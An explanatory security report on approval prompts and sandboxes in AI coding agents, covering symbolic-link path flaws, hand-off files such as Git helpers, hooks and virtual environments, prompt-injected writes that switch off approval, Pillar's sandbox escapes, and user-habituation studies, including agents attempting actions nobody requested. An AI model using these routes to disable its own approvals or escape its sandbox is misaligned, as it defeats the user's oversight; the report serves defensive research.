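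An accurate approval prompt helps only if someone reads it. Build servers that test each proposed change often run agents with automatic approval, so the same attack can succeed there without anyone reviewing the command. For attacks on a developer's machine, several vendors declined the report because the user had approved the command.

### Approvals that outlive what the user saw

The action can also change after the user approves an accurate prompt. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) distinguishes these cases from those in which the prompt misrepresents the action from the start.

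CVE-2025-54136, a vulnerability in Cursor, is a simple example. A project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, each with a name, a command that starts the server and any arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor remembered the approval by the entry's name alone.

```
faulty:   if entry.name in approved: start(entry)
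          else: ask

correct:  if entire entry matches an approved entry: start(entry)
          else: ask
```

Suppose Ana approves a server called `nutrition` that looks up the calories in a recipe. A colleague, or someone who has taken over the colleague's account, later changes the command under that name. The faulty version of Cursor would apply her earlier approval to the new command and run it without asking her, every time she opened the project.

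*CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists Cursor versions 1.2.4 and earlier as affected. It notes that someone who could edit the file on the user's machine could also exploit the flaw. Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but the researchers' tests showed that any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt.

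The repair brings Cursor closer to object-bound approval, in which an approval is valid only for the exact file and content that the reviewer saw. It probably does not fully meet that standard. If an entry starts a script in the repository, someone can change the script without changing the entry. The comparison would then find no difference, and Ana would run code she had never approved. The strict comparison also prompts her when only a space has changed, which gives her one more thing to click through.

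An approved command can do something the user didn't expect even when its text hasn't changed. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested this in Claude Code with harmless tasks and no attacker. In one test, the user had approved an exact Git command that saves a set of changes. The repository had a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically, which added every modified file to the set. The agent ran exactly that command, but in 9 of 20 runs it saved an edit the user had not meant to include. Because Wang planted the hook, the result shows that the mismatch can occur but provides little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary projects.

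Wang also counts an approval as misapplied if a later session or a subordinate agent relies on it without explicit permission. This rule is stricter than Claude Code's, which lets the user allow a shell command for the whole project, so the product may be doing exactly what the user chose. If Ana allows the agent to run her tests without asking, she probably wants it to be able to do so tomorrow too. But her choice may also cover things that did not exist when she made it.

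Broad standing approvals are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allowed anything an interpreter such as Python can run, which Anthropic regards as practically equivalent to allowing any command. About 62 per cent of users had used bypass mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. These users often see no prompt, so its wording makes no difference.

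Links can cause the same problem more quickly, because a program can replace a link after the user approves a write and before the write happens. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) simulated this swap against several approval designs in *Approve What, Exactly?*. The swap succeeded in every trial when the user had approved a whole run or session, and in none when the approval was tied to the exact action. The researchers expected this, because an approval that does not specify an action cannot exclude a different one.

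### Do users read the prompts?

Anthropic initially reported that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it gave the figure as 97 per cent. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless.

Anthropic suspects that users approve requests out of habit, and supports this by comparing how often they reject requests (3 per cent) with how often they reject Claude's plans (39 per cent). Users evidently read some of what they are shown. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and few have strong preferences about a routine command. The difference between the two rates therefore does not measure how many dangerous requests users overlook.

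Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these respondents, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents were probably less careful than they reported, as people tend to overstate their own diligence.

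The same survey found that 31.8 per cent of respondents check which file the request names. A prompt that displays a link's name instead of its target misleads these people despite their check. People who approve by default would have approved the request whichever name it displayed.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not reliably review its actions with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and asked separately about the code agents write and the actions they take. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance.

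Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve actions without close review for four of the seven types, including privileged commands and access to secrets. This may be because a diff gives them something concrete to examine. In the flawed version of Cursor, though, a developer who inspected the diff would have read the correct text under the wrong path.

Wu and colleagues found that 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little support to the idea that publicity about misleading prompts will make users read them more closely, though it does not show that knowledge makes people careless.

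Scrutiny may also decline with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared people's early and late reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. The paper attributes the pattern mainly to habit under a growing workload. This is indirect evidence about permission prompts, because a prompt interrupts someone in the middle of a task, while a pull request is finished work that can wait for a reviewer.

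The most direct test comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome because it used the results to justify making auto mode the default. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The prompt displayed the command accurately, but only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The auto-mode classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

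Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a paid study could do real damage. Developers protecting their own files may well do better, but they would have to do much better before anyone could rely on manual approval as the main defence.

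Non-developers approved fewer unwanted actions in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 non-developers to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted seven actions that nobody had requested, and the prompts described them accurately in plain language. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 per cent of the unrequested ones.

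Some of these approvals were probably sincere, since participants seem to have distinguished welcome help from unwelcome help. They approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88.2 per cent of the time, but a public post about their travels only 20.6 per cent of the time. Another group wrote their own rules in advance, mostly chose to have the agent ask them, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. They still reported a high degree of control, so users' sense of control is a poor measure of how well they are protected.

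### How much would an accurate prompt help?

Wiz argues that users cannot give informed consent to a write if the prompt conceals its target. Adversa AI agrees and adds that users need enough context to judge whether the action is safe. However, the tester study suggests that a tired or busy person will approve the request anyway, in which case showing the correct path may change very little.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring what better information achieves. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each group a different kind of approval prompt. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of which would have broken a restriction the user had set.

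Participants who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact arguments of the tool call approved 43.3 per cent. A third group, who also saw the original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, approved 32.5 per cent. The last group, who saw the same information arranged around a statement of what the action would do in combination with the earlier steps, approved 24.2 per cent.

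Adding the exact arguments, the step most like replacing a link's name with the resolved path, reduced unsafe approvals by 11.7 percentage points. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the estimate is rough because each group had only 20 people and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. The requests were also limited to email, documents and purchasing. The further gain from stating the consequence is also uncertain, since the interval around the adjusted estimate is consistent with no effect.

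The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 33.2 seconds with the statement of consequences. Approval of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent. A developer who faces dozens of prompts a day might not stay that attentive, and 12 decisions in a 20-minute session are too few to show whether the benefit lasts.

The study suggests that a resolved path may not be enough on its own. Ana might see the true location of a file and still not know that it controls who can log in to her computer. A prompt that included this fact would give her the context that Adversa AI has in mind. The agent program can supply such an explanation for a list of well-known files, but not for every file on the disk.

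Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as automated approvers. These models read every word of a request, so their decisions show more clearly how much the displayed information matters. They refused 30 per cent of the attacks when they saw only the agent's own description, and 98 per cent when trusted software generated the description from the actual call.

The details fit the argument for accurate prompts, since an approver can only react to evidence on the screen. No model caught an attack when the agent's description left out every trace of it, as with a substituted recipient. When the description repeated a suspicious web address, the models caught 96 per cent of those attacks without further help. The fuller description also led the models to refuse 16 per cent of harmless requests, though most of these refusals came from placeholder text in the test material.

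The table puts these results side by side. The requests differed from study to study, so the percentages are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Who decided | What the approver saw | Harmful or unrequested actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | The exact dangerous command | 86.4% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | An accurate plain-language description | 40.3% |
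| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | A short description | 55.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | The exact arguments | 43.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | The arguments, the restriction and a full log | 32.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% |
| Kodathala and colleagues | 15 language models | The agent's own description | 70% |
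| Kodathala and colleagues | 15 language models | A description generated from the actual call | 2% |

None of these studies showed developers the same file write once with the link's name and once with the resolved path. The best guess is that an accurate path would prevent a modest share of harmful approvals. It can't help people who don't read the prompt. But even careful readers have little information to judge the write by when the path is wrong, so fatigue is not a good reason to leave the prompt inaccurate. The program has to resolve the path for its own check anyway, so displaying it takes almost no extra work.

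Accurate information matters at least as much when a classifier replaces the user. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool results from the auto-mode classifier's input so that neither the agent nor a malicious file can influence it to approve an action. This is a sensible precaution, but it also removes any message where the model identified a link's real target. If the tool call contains only the link's name, the classifier may have less information than the model it is supposed to check. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, including the state of the Git repository, but does not mention resolved paths among the additions.

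The number of prompts a person sees may matter as much as their wording. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that sent many requests still obtained approval in 45 to 60 per cent of attempts, even when the prompts were accurate and their number was limited. The simulated person's error rates were assumptions, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't measure it. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in the tester study is better evidence because it comes from real people. If Ana has approved 50 harmless edits in her recipes folder, she is less likely to notice that the next prompt gives a path outside it.

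## Can a write inside the workspace be dangerous?

Suppose Ana's agent resolves every path correctly and every approval prompt names the right file. An attacker can still do harm with a write inside her recipes folder, because other programs on her computer read files there and act on them. A hand-off file is a file inside the workspace that another program later executes or follows as instructions.

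A write inside the workspace can be dangerous if the file holds the agent's own settings, because the change may switch off approval for everything the agent does next. It can also be dangerous if another program runs the file or a command written in it, because that code runs outside the agent's sandbox with the full access of the user's account.

### Files that other programs act on

Developers have long kept instructions for building, testing and running a project next to its code, so that everyone who downloads the project gets the same setup. The table lists the main kinds.

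| Kind of file | Ordinary purpose | Program that acts on it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent settings | Set permissions and modes | The agent program | At startup or when the settings change |
| Definitions of MCP servers | Give the command that starts each server | The agent program | When a session starts or the project opens |
| Hooks | Run a script at a fixed point, such as the end of the agent's turn | The agent program, or Git for its own hooks | At that point |
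| Editor tasks | Build or test the project | The editor | When the user starts one or, if so configured, when the folder opens |
| Git metadata | Stores the repository's history and settings | Git, which the editor often starts by itself | During routine commands such as a status check |
| Virtual environments | Give a project its own Python interpreter and packages | The editor's Python extension | When it looks for interpreters |

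Writes to Git metadata or a virtual environment can cause code to run, even though these look the least like programs. One Git setting names a helper that reports which files have changed, so that Git doesn't have to scan the whole project. Git runs this helper during an ordinary status check. The Python extension runs each interpreter it finds to learn its version.

Workspace trust does little to stop this, because Ana trusted her recipes folder before the agent started work. The same confirmation covers a task that the agent writes there an hour later.

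Some hand-off files arrive with a repository, so the attack needs no agent. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), Cursor 3.2.16 for Windows ran a program with Git's name if it found one in the project's main folder, at startup and at regular intervals afterwards. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* attributes this to Cursor searching the workspace, among other places, for Git. Reviewing someone else's changes can have a similar effect. Lumia Security found that when Cursor started a subordinate agent to review a pull request, it loaded the project configuration, including hooks, from that pull request.

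The agent program may trigger the helper by running Git itself. Grith, a security vendor, describes research from September 2026 that found eight such flaws in seven coding agents, four of them still unpatched at publication. When Grith tested one version of Git, a protective setting that Git introduced in 2022 did not stop the helper from running. Clearing the helper setting on each call did stop it, and Grith says Claude Code now does this.

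### Writes that switch approval off

GitHub Copilot had a flaw of this kind in 2025, CVE-2025-53773. Copilot's agent in VS Code could change files in the workspace without approval, including the project's editor settings. One of those settings turned off confirmation for the agent's later actions. An attacker who could steer the model could have it change that setting and then run shell commands without the user's approval. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025.

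One unapproved write of this kind removes the protection of every later approval prompt, however clear the prompt or careful the user. The SymJack attack also wrote to a settings file, but it needed a symbolic link to reach it.

According to Vulners' entry for CVE-2026-25725, Claude Code's sandbox failed to protect the project's settings file if the file did not exist when the program started. The folder around it was writable, so a sandboxed command could create the file and add configuration that would persist. Like the path checks that mishandled new files, the sandbox did not account for files that could be created later. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2. Cymulate's *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* reports that researchers escaped several vendors' sandboxes through the agents' own configuration, without breaking the operating system's limits.

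A settings file can also run code directly. Check Point Research tested Claude Code with a project whose settings contained a hook. The hook's command ran as soon as the tester accepted the opening trust dialog, with no second prompt. According to the dialog, Claude might execute files "with your permission", which a reasonable person would take to mean that another prompt would follow.

MCP server definitions caused the same problem in Codex CLI. Expert Insights' *OpenAI Codex CLI Flaw Enabled Silent RCE Through Project Files* (2025) reports that Codex loaded these definitions from a project's local configuration whenever someone ran it inside the repository. Check Point Research found that Codex trusted the configuration based on its location, without checking its contents, so a colleague could replace a harmless entry with a malicious one without triggering a new prompt. Cursor had the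 same weakness because it approved servers by name. TechNadu's *Codex CLI Flaw Allowed Silent Remote Code Execution Through Malicious Repository Configurations* identifies the Codex flaw as CVE-2025-61260 and says OpenAI fixed it in version 0.23.0 by preventing project files from redirecting Codex to their own configuration.

### Seven ways out of the sandbox

The largest collection of such cases comes from the security company Pillar Security, which published seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity on 20 July 2026. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) argue in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later act on. Five of the seven fit that description well, while the other two relied on services already running on the computer.

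The hook flaw in Cursor, CVE-2026-48124, came from its support for hooks in Claude Code's format, which it read from a Claude settings file in the workspace. A sandboxed agent could create that file, and when the agent's turn ended, Cursor ran the command in it on the user's machine without asking. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, blames the compatibility feature, which lacked the protection that executable configuration needs. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.5 and adds that a malicious workspace could already contain the file, without the agent creating it.

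Cursor also let the agent replace the Python interpreter in a virtual environment. The Python extension ran outside the sandbox, so it ran the replacement with the user's full privileges the next time it looked for interpreters. The flaw became CVE-2026-73217 in August, after Pillar had published. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-73217* advises users to inspect existing virtual environments as well as update Cursor. That is sensible, since an update does not restore an interpreter an agent has already replaced.

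In Antigravity, the agent could write an editor task that ran when the user next opened the project. VS Code normally asks the user before running such a task, but the agent could also change the setting that controls this prompt. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the task then ran outside Secure Mode, Antigravity's stricter protection. The attack used both results of a hand-off write, with one file removing a prompt and another supplying the command.

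The Codex flaw began with a Git command that displays past changes. Codex ran it without approval because it was on a list of commands that Codex considered safe. Fogel (2026), in *GitPwned*, found that one of the command's options writes its output to a file, which could be the repository's Git configuration. The new configuration could name a program for Git to run the next time someone compared changes. A sandbox rule that made Git's folder read-only would not have helped, because Codex ran the listed commands outside the sandbox.

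The people who first assessed Fogel's report could not reproduce the attack because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, so the surrounding program has to be safe when the model complies. OpenAI accepted the report and rated the flaw 8.6. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, Codex now inspects each Git command's arguments and asks for approval unless the command only reads.

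Two findings did not depend on a hand-off file. In *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026), the agent used Docker Desktop, a program that runs isolated containers, to do what the sandbox blocked. Docker's privileged background process runs outside the sandbox and could start a container with access to the user's home folder. The attack needed network access, which Cursor users had to turn on.

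Lisichkin's *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (2026) describes a sandbox profile that allowed everything it did not explicitly forbid. The agent could combine several macOS features that the profile left open to make the operating system start a program outside the sandbox. This worked only if the user had turned off Secure Mode and let commands run automatically, which limits how many people were exposed. Lisichkin points out that these users probably turned on the sandbox so they could stop approving commands.

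| Product | What ran or acted outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A command from a hook | Fixed in 3.0.0, CVE-2026-48124 |
| Cursor | A helper named in Git metadata | Fixed in 3.0.0, no CVE at publication |
| Cursor | A replaced Python interpreter | Fixed in 3.1.2, CVE-2026-73217 |
| Codex CLI | A program named in Git's configuration | Fixed in 0.95.0, no CVE |
| Antigravity | An editor task | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
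| Antigravity | A program started by macOS | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Docker Desktop | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0, CVE-2026-73218; informational for OpenAI; not a bug for Gemini CLI's team |

Pillar's summary lists the Docker issue as fixed, but only Cursor has fixed it. OpenAI paid for the report but declined to assign a CVE, because its current permissions require users to allow Docker access explicitly. Gemini CLI's team replied that its documentation already described the risk. Google judged both Antigravity flaws difficult to exploit. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, citing another news site, reports that Google did not patch them.

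### Deciding which files need approval

If an agent program required approval for every write in the workspace, Ana would have to approve each spelling correction. Products therefore require approval only for writes to certain files.

The simplest way to block dangerous writes inside the workspace is a list of protected names. Antigravity blocked writes to `.git` and to several files in `.vscode`, the folder for VS Code's project settings, but its list omitted the file that defines tasks. Google could add that name in one line. Lisichkin objects that this would fix only one omission, since there will usually be another unlisted file that runs automatically.

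Protecting whole folders covers files that nobody thought to list individually. Claude Code protects `.git` and `.claude` this way. The drawback is an occasional prompt about a harmless file in the same folder. The list of folders can still be incomplete, as it was when Cursor began applying configuration from another product's folder. Commey found a further gap in an early version of the prototype confinement system. Its sandbox protected everything beneath the folder that holds GitHub's automated build instructions, but not the folder's name. A script could write the instructions in an ordinary folder and then give that folder the protected name. The repaired version also blocks the renaming.

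Both kinds of list assume that a dangerous file has a predictable name or location, but Git lets a developer store a repository's metadata in a folder with any name. Git finds that folder by reading its path from a small file called `.git`. Suppose the agent creates such a repository in Ana's workspace and puts its metadata in a folder called `pantry`. Git's settings for the repository are now in `pantry/config`.

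Cursor's macOS sandbox refused writes to any path ending in `.git/config`, so it would have allowed a write to `pantry/config`. Resolving the path would not have changed that decision, because `pantry/config` is a real file inside the workspace and no link is involved. Cohen (2026) showed in *Git directories do not have to be called .git* that Cursor's Git extension detected a new repository of this kind and ran a status check on it. Git then started the helper named in the settings, outside the sandbox and without a prompt.

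```
faulty:   if path ends with ".git/config": refuse
correct:  if path is in a folder that Git uses for metadata: refuse
          if the write would turn its folder into a repository: ask
```

Cursor had already fixed a more direct version of this problem. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records that before version 2.5, an agent could write to poorly protected settings and hooks in `.git` itself.

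The correct version needs both of its rules. A program that looks only at the folder's current contents will find nothing unusual if the agent writes the settings before the files that identify a repository. Commey's prototype therefore requires approval before the agent writes any file called `HEAD`, because Git will not accept a folder as a repository without one. That rule alone would miss a change to the settings of an existing repository with an unusual folder name, so the program must also follow the pointer in the `.git` file, as Codex does.

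Python environments need the same treatment. Cursor's Python extension searched two levels of folders and recognised an environment by the files in it. In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (Lisichkin, 2026), the extension ran interpreters from folders whose names had nothing to do with Python, so blocking the usual names would not have stopped this. Commey's rules apply whatever the folder is called because they name the interpreter and the marker file that identifies an environment.

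Commey tested eight attacks that relied on hand-off files. All eight succeeded against an ordinary command sandbox, but none succeeded against the prototype, which uses a separate broker program to enforce its rules. The broker held five for approval and blocked three. This result is encouraging, but it may overstate how well the rules work, because the same person wrote both the rules and the attacks. For editor tasks and agent hooks, the test also checked only that the harmful content had reached the file, without running an editor.

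Rules about function need additions as new tools come into use. If Ana installs an extension that runs some other kind of file, the agent program will not protect that file until someone adds a rule for it. Such rules also apply to legitimate work, such as creating a virtual environment, which is a normal part of starting a Python project.

### Build scripts and tests

Suppose Ana has a script that turns her recipes into a website, and she asks the agent to add a contents page. The agent has to edit the script, and its changes will run with her account's full access the next time she runs the script in her own terminal. A path rule can detect that the script has changed, but it can't distinguish a useful change from a malicious one, because both affect the same file at the same path. Commey concedes that only a review of the change, not a path rule, can judge an edited build file or test.

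Requiring approval every time the agent edits a script or a test would produce many prompts, because a coding agent's main job is to write code that will later run. People who see many prompts tend to approve them. A standing approval for the user's test command increases the risk, since the agent can then edit a test and run it immediately. An active sandbox would limit the damage.

Ana has more protection with a build script than with a Git helper or a replaced interpreter, because she chooses when to run the script and can review the agent's edit first. Git does not track its own metadata, and developers usually exclude virtual environments from version control, so a harmful change to either may never appear in the diff. The editor may then run the helper or interpreter without any action from her. Path rules are therefore most valuable for files that run automatically and don't appear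 in the changes she reviews.

A successful test run inside the sandbox is limited evidence that a script is safe. A malicious script can detect the sandbox, do nothing harmful there, and do its damage later in the user's terminal.

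## How are these weaknesses found, and how many products have them?

The GhostApproval research began when someone at Wiz, while using a coding agent, wondered how it would handle a symbolic link. The agent followed the link out of the workspace, so Wiz ran the same test on other products and reported the flaw in six. Testing many products for one old flaw takes little effort, because the tester needs no source code, only a copy of each product and a test folder. If products from several companies have the flaw, the cause is probably a shared assumption rather than one programmer's mistake. But the method finds only the flaw the tester is looking for, and it may not reveal the cause.

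Wiz's account of the Cursor weakness describes only the misleading diff and the write through the link. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), Cursor did resolve the path before writing, but when that failed, it fell back to the original path and wrote without approval. Resolution failed if the link's target did not exist, or if the agent had removed permission to read the path. Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server had a similar error-handling mistake. Wiz and INCIBE differ on whether Cursor asked the user first, and a developer who had only Wiz's account might have corrected the dialog and left the error handling unchanged.

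### Recording traffic and reading code

A researcher can place a proxy between the agent program and the model to record the messages they exchange. Lee and colleagues did this for *Takedown*, using a general web proxy for products that did not let them choose the model's address. The recordings show which files the program puts into the prompt and which path the model requests, but not what the program does with that path, because the check and the write happen later, on the user's machine.

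Reading source code reveals branches that ordinary use rarely reaches. *Bad Vibes* (Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, examined how agents resolve the path of a file that does not exist yet. The researchers found a race between checking the path and using it, but an attacker did not need to win it because most agents fell back to the original path, as Cursor did. A link among the parent folders was enough to create a new file elsewhere on the disk.

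The same researchers, who work at Palo Alto Networks, found a flaw in how Claude Code's sandbox prepared its rules. Before each command, the sandbox resolved the paths of the folders the command could write to. A sandboxed command could place a symbolic link to the root directory at one of those paths, and the next command's sandbox then allowed writes everywhere. Resolving a path is normally correct, so this flaw is easy to miss unless someone reading the code follows the path from one command to the next.

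Researchers have to reverse-engineer closed products from the program the vendor ships. Lee and colleagues started with open-source agents and used their structure as a guide to the closed ones. In two products, part of the program ran on the vendor's servers, where they could not examine it, so they relied on recorded behaviour.

Researchers can also learn from a published advisory where to look next. Manifold Security's September 2026 research on Git helpers, for example, covered a type of flaw that other groups already knew about. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), another company, Sonar, had reported the same weakness in April. On the day Manifold published its research, OpenAI published three CVEs for the weakness in Codex and credited three unrelated groups.

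Researchers often search for variants of known flaws, so several of them often report the same one. Cursor declined Adversa AI's SymJack report as a duplicate because another researcher had already reported how Cursor handles links. Such duplicates inflate any count of reports, and they suggest that the flaws are easy for both attackers and researchers to find.

### Checking the disk

A program may report a refusal after it has changed a file, and the model may describe an edit that never happened, so Commey's attack tests check file contents and logs instead of the reply. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) applied the same principle to shell commands in eight agents.

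Li first gives each command to the vendor's unmodified checker and records whether it allows the command. Li then runs the command in an isolated container and records which programs start and which files change. A case counts as a violation only if the checker allowed the command and the run had an effect the policy forbids, so the total excludes harmless commands.

All eight checkers allowed some violations. In 55 cases built from ordinary inspection tools, each allowed between 9 and 47. The checkers read these commands correctly, but some tools that normally only display text can also write a file or start a program when run with certain arguments. To someone who saw only the verdict, the checker would have seemed to be reasonably approving a read-only tool.

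The Codex result shows why testers should run the whole product as well as its parts. Codex's read-only sandbox, tested on its own, prevented lasting changes to files in all 55 cases. But when Li added allow rules for the same tools, Codex ran matching commands outside the sandbox, and 39 of the 55 cases succeeded. Li reported these flaws to the vendors on 22 November 2026 and withheld the details needed to reproduce several of them.

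Inspecting the disk shows changes only in the folders that the tester monitors, and it doesn't show whether the agent has read a file. Li's study excludes reads outside the workspace.

A test can also miss a flaw in the program around the model if the model declines to act. When Li tested the complete products with two models, one of them failed to produce the forbidden effect in 12 of 46 trials. In nine of those 12, the model declined to use the shell, and a vendor's check prevented the effect in only one. In four products, Li also replaced the model with fixed responses, which shows what the program does when the model complies.

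### Flaws found by AI systems

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes how agents built on general-purpose language models found flaws in operating-system kernels, firmware, Windows drivers and web applications. Its targets did not include coding agents.

Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers a One-Click RCE Vulnerability* that an AI analyser built by the company AISLE found a flaw shared by Cursor, VS Code and Antigravity. Clicking a link in a commit message, the note that a developer attaches to a saved change, could run commands on the user's machine. The flaw did not involve symbolic links.

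The other project, ShellSieve, tests denylists, which are lists of commands that an agent must not run. A language model proposes ways around a list, and the system runs each one in a sandbox to see whether it works. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, ShellSieve tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub and found that 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of them were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

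This approach should suit path checks well, since the tester can compare the disk before and after each attempt to see clearly whether it worked. None of these three projects reports a path-resolution flaw in a coding agent, but that probably reflects what people chose to test. A model that can find a flaw in a kernel can probably find one in a path check. AI systems may already have helped to find some of the known flaws, since advisories usually credit people and not their tools.

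### The Takedown study

*Takedown*, published in September 2025 by Lee and colleagues at KAIST, a university in South Korea, is the most systematic comparison of file tools. It covers eight agents. Lee and colleagues called them A1 to A8 and withheld their names and versions because the vendors were still handling the reports. Four were VS Code extensions, the other four came as part of their own editors, and five of the eight were open source.

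The researchers combined the methods described above. They first listed each agent's tools and the places where hostile text could enter. Then they recorded the agent's traffic while it worked through prompts from two existing test suites and extra prompts for file editing and shell commands. They monitored its settings for changes, and finally read or reverse-engineered its code where they could.

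The file-tool tests form a grid of 14 cells for each agent. Twelve cells cover reads and writes, inside and outside the workspace, with the file named by its full path, by a path relative to the current folder, or through a symbolic link. The other two cover reading and writing configuration files. Each cell records whether the agent always acted, asked for approval or never acted.

Three agents (A2, A4 and A7) read files outside the workspace without approval, and A4 also wrote to them. Six of the seven agents with file tools mishandled links that led outside the workspace; the exception was A8. According to the paper, all agents except A8 mishandled these links, but that count includes A6, which has no results in the grid because it had no file tools and reached files only through the shell.

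A test of writes without links would have found only one of the six faulty agents. Only A4 wrote to an ordinary outside path without approval. The other five apparently had a check that worked unless the path went through a link.

Lee and colleagues also combined flaws into complete attacks that began with a web page the attacker controlled. They ran commands of their choice in five agents with default settings and without the user's approval. In four, they could copy files from anywhere on the disk to an outside server.

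The paper's disclosure table lists 15 issues in five agents. Five of the issues concern how an agent splits a command line into separate commands, three concern approval and three concern file operations. Two let the model call tools that the user had turned off, and the last two concern a list of allowed commands and a diagram viewer. Two issues received CVEs, both for splitting commands incorrectly. Two reports were duplicates according to the paper's text, but three are marked as duplicates in the table.

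Six of the eight agents mishandled symbolic links, but none of the 15 entries in the disclosure table mentions this flaw, so a count based on the table would miss it. The table omits any issue that a vendor considered intended behaviour and would not fix. The paper says this was largely because the vendors' requirements did not cover attacks that begin with something the user does, such as asking the agent to fetch a web page. The link flaw may have been among the omitted issues, but the paper does not say so.

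A8 received one of the two CVEs even though it was the only agent that handled links correctly. Correct link handling is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a product is secure.

### A test grid for one product

A fuller grid would cover the eight path forms in the table, which are based on known flaws. A tester would try a read and a write with each form through the file tool, a shell command and the product's editor extension. That makes 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 cases for each operating system, or 144 across Linux, macOS and Windows.

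| Path form | Example in Ana's workspace | Passing result for a write |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring folder with a similar name | `/home/ana/recipes-old/soup.txt` | Refusal, or a prompt that names this file |
| Parent-directory steps | `../lists/shopping.txt` | Refusal, or a prompt that names the file in `lists` |
| Link as the last component | `shopping.txt` | Refusal, or a prompt that names the file in `lists` |
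| Link among the parent folders | `desserts/cake.txt` | Refusal, or a prompt that names the file in `shared/desserts` |
| Link whose target does not exist | `plan.txt`, a link to a missing file in `lists` | Refusal, or a prompt that names the new file in `lists` |
| Protected file with different capitals | An editor settings file | The same protection as for the usual spelling, if the disk ignores case |
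| Hard link | `budget.txt` | Refusal, or a prompt that says the file has another name |
| Folder replaced by a link after the check | `drafts/cake.txt` | No change in `lists` |

A write passes if the right file changed and the prompt named it, or if the program refused and no file changed. The tester has to compare the files on disk before the prompt appears, while it is on the screen and after the user answers. A program fails if it writes to the file before the user answers, even if the prompt names the right file. It also fails if it writes to the right file but the prompt shows a misleading name.

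A read doesn't change the disk, so testing for one requires different evidence. The tester can put a unique, harmless phrase in each outside file and search the recorded traffic for it. If the phrase reaches the model before the user approves the read, the case fails.

The three routes are separate because a repair to one may not reach the others. *Bad Vibes* reports that Claude Code's permission to edit files also allowed some shell commands that move and copy them, without the same restrictions. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), an article in the Korean outlet Wikitree, reports a researcher's claim that the approval window in version 2.1.322 of Claude Code's VS Code extension still hid a link's destination after Anthropic had improved the command-line version. The researcher also said that Anthropic had closed the report as informational.

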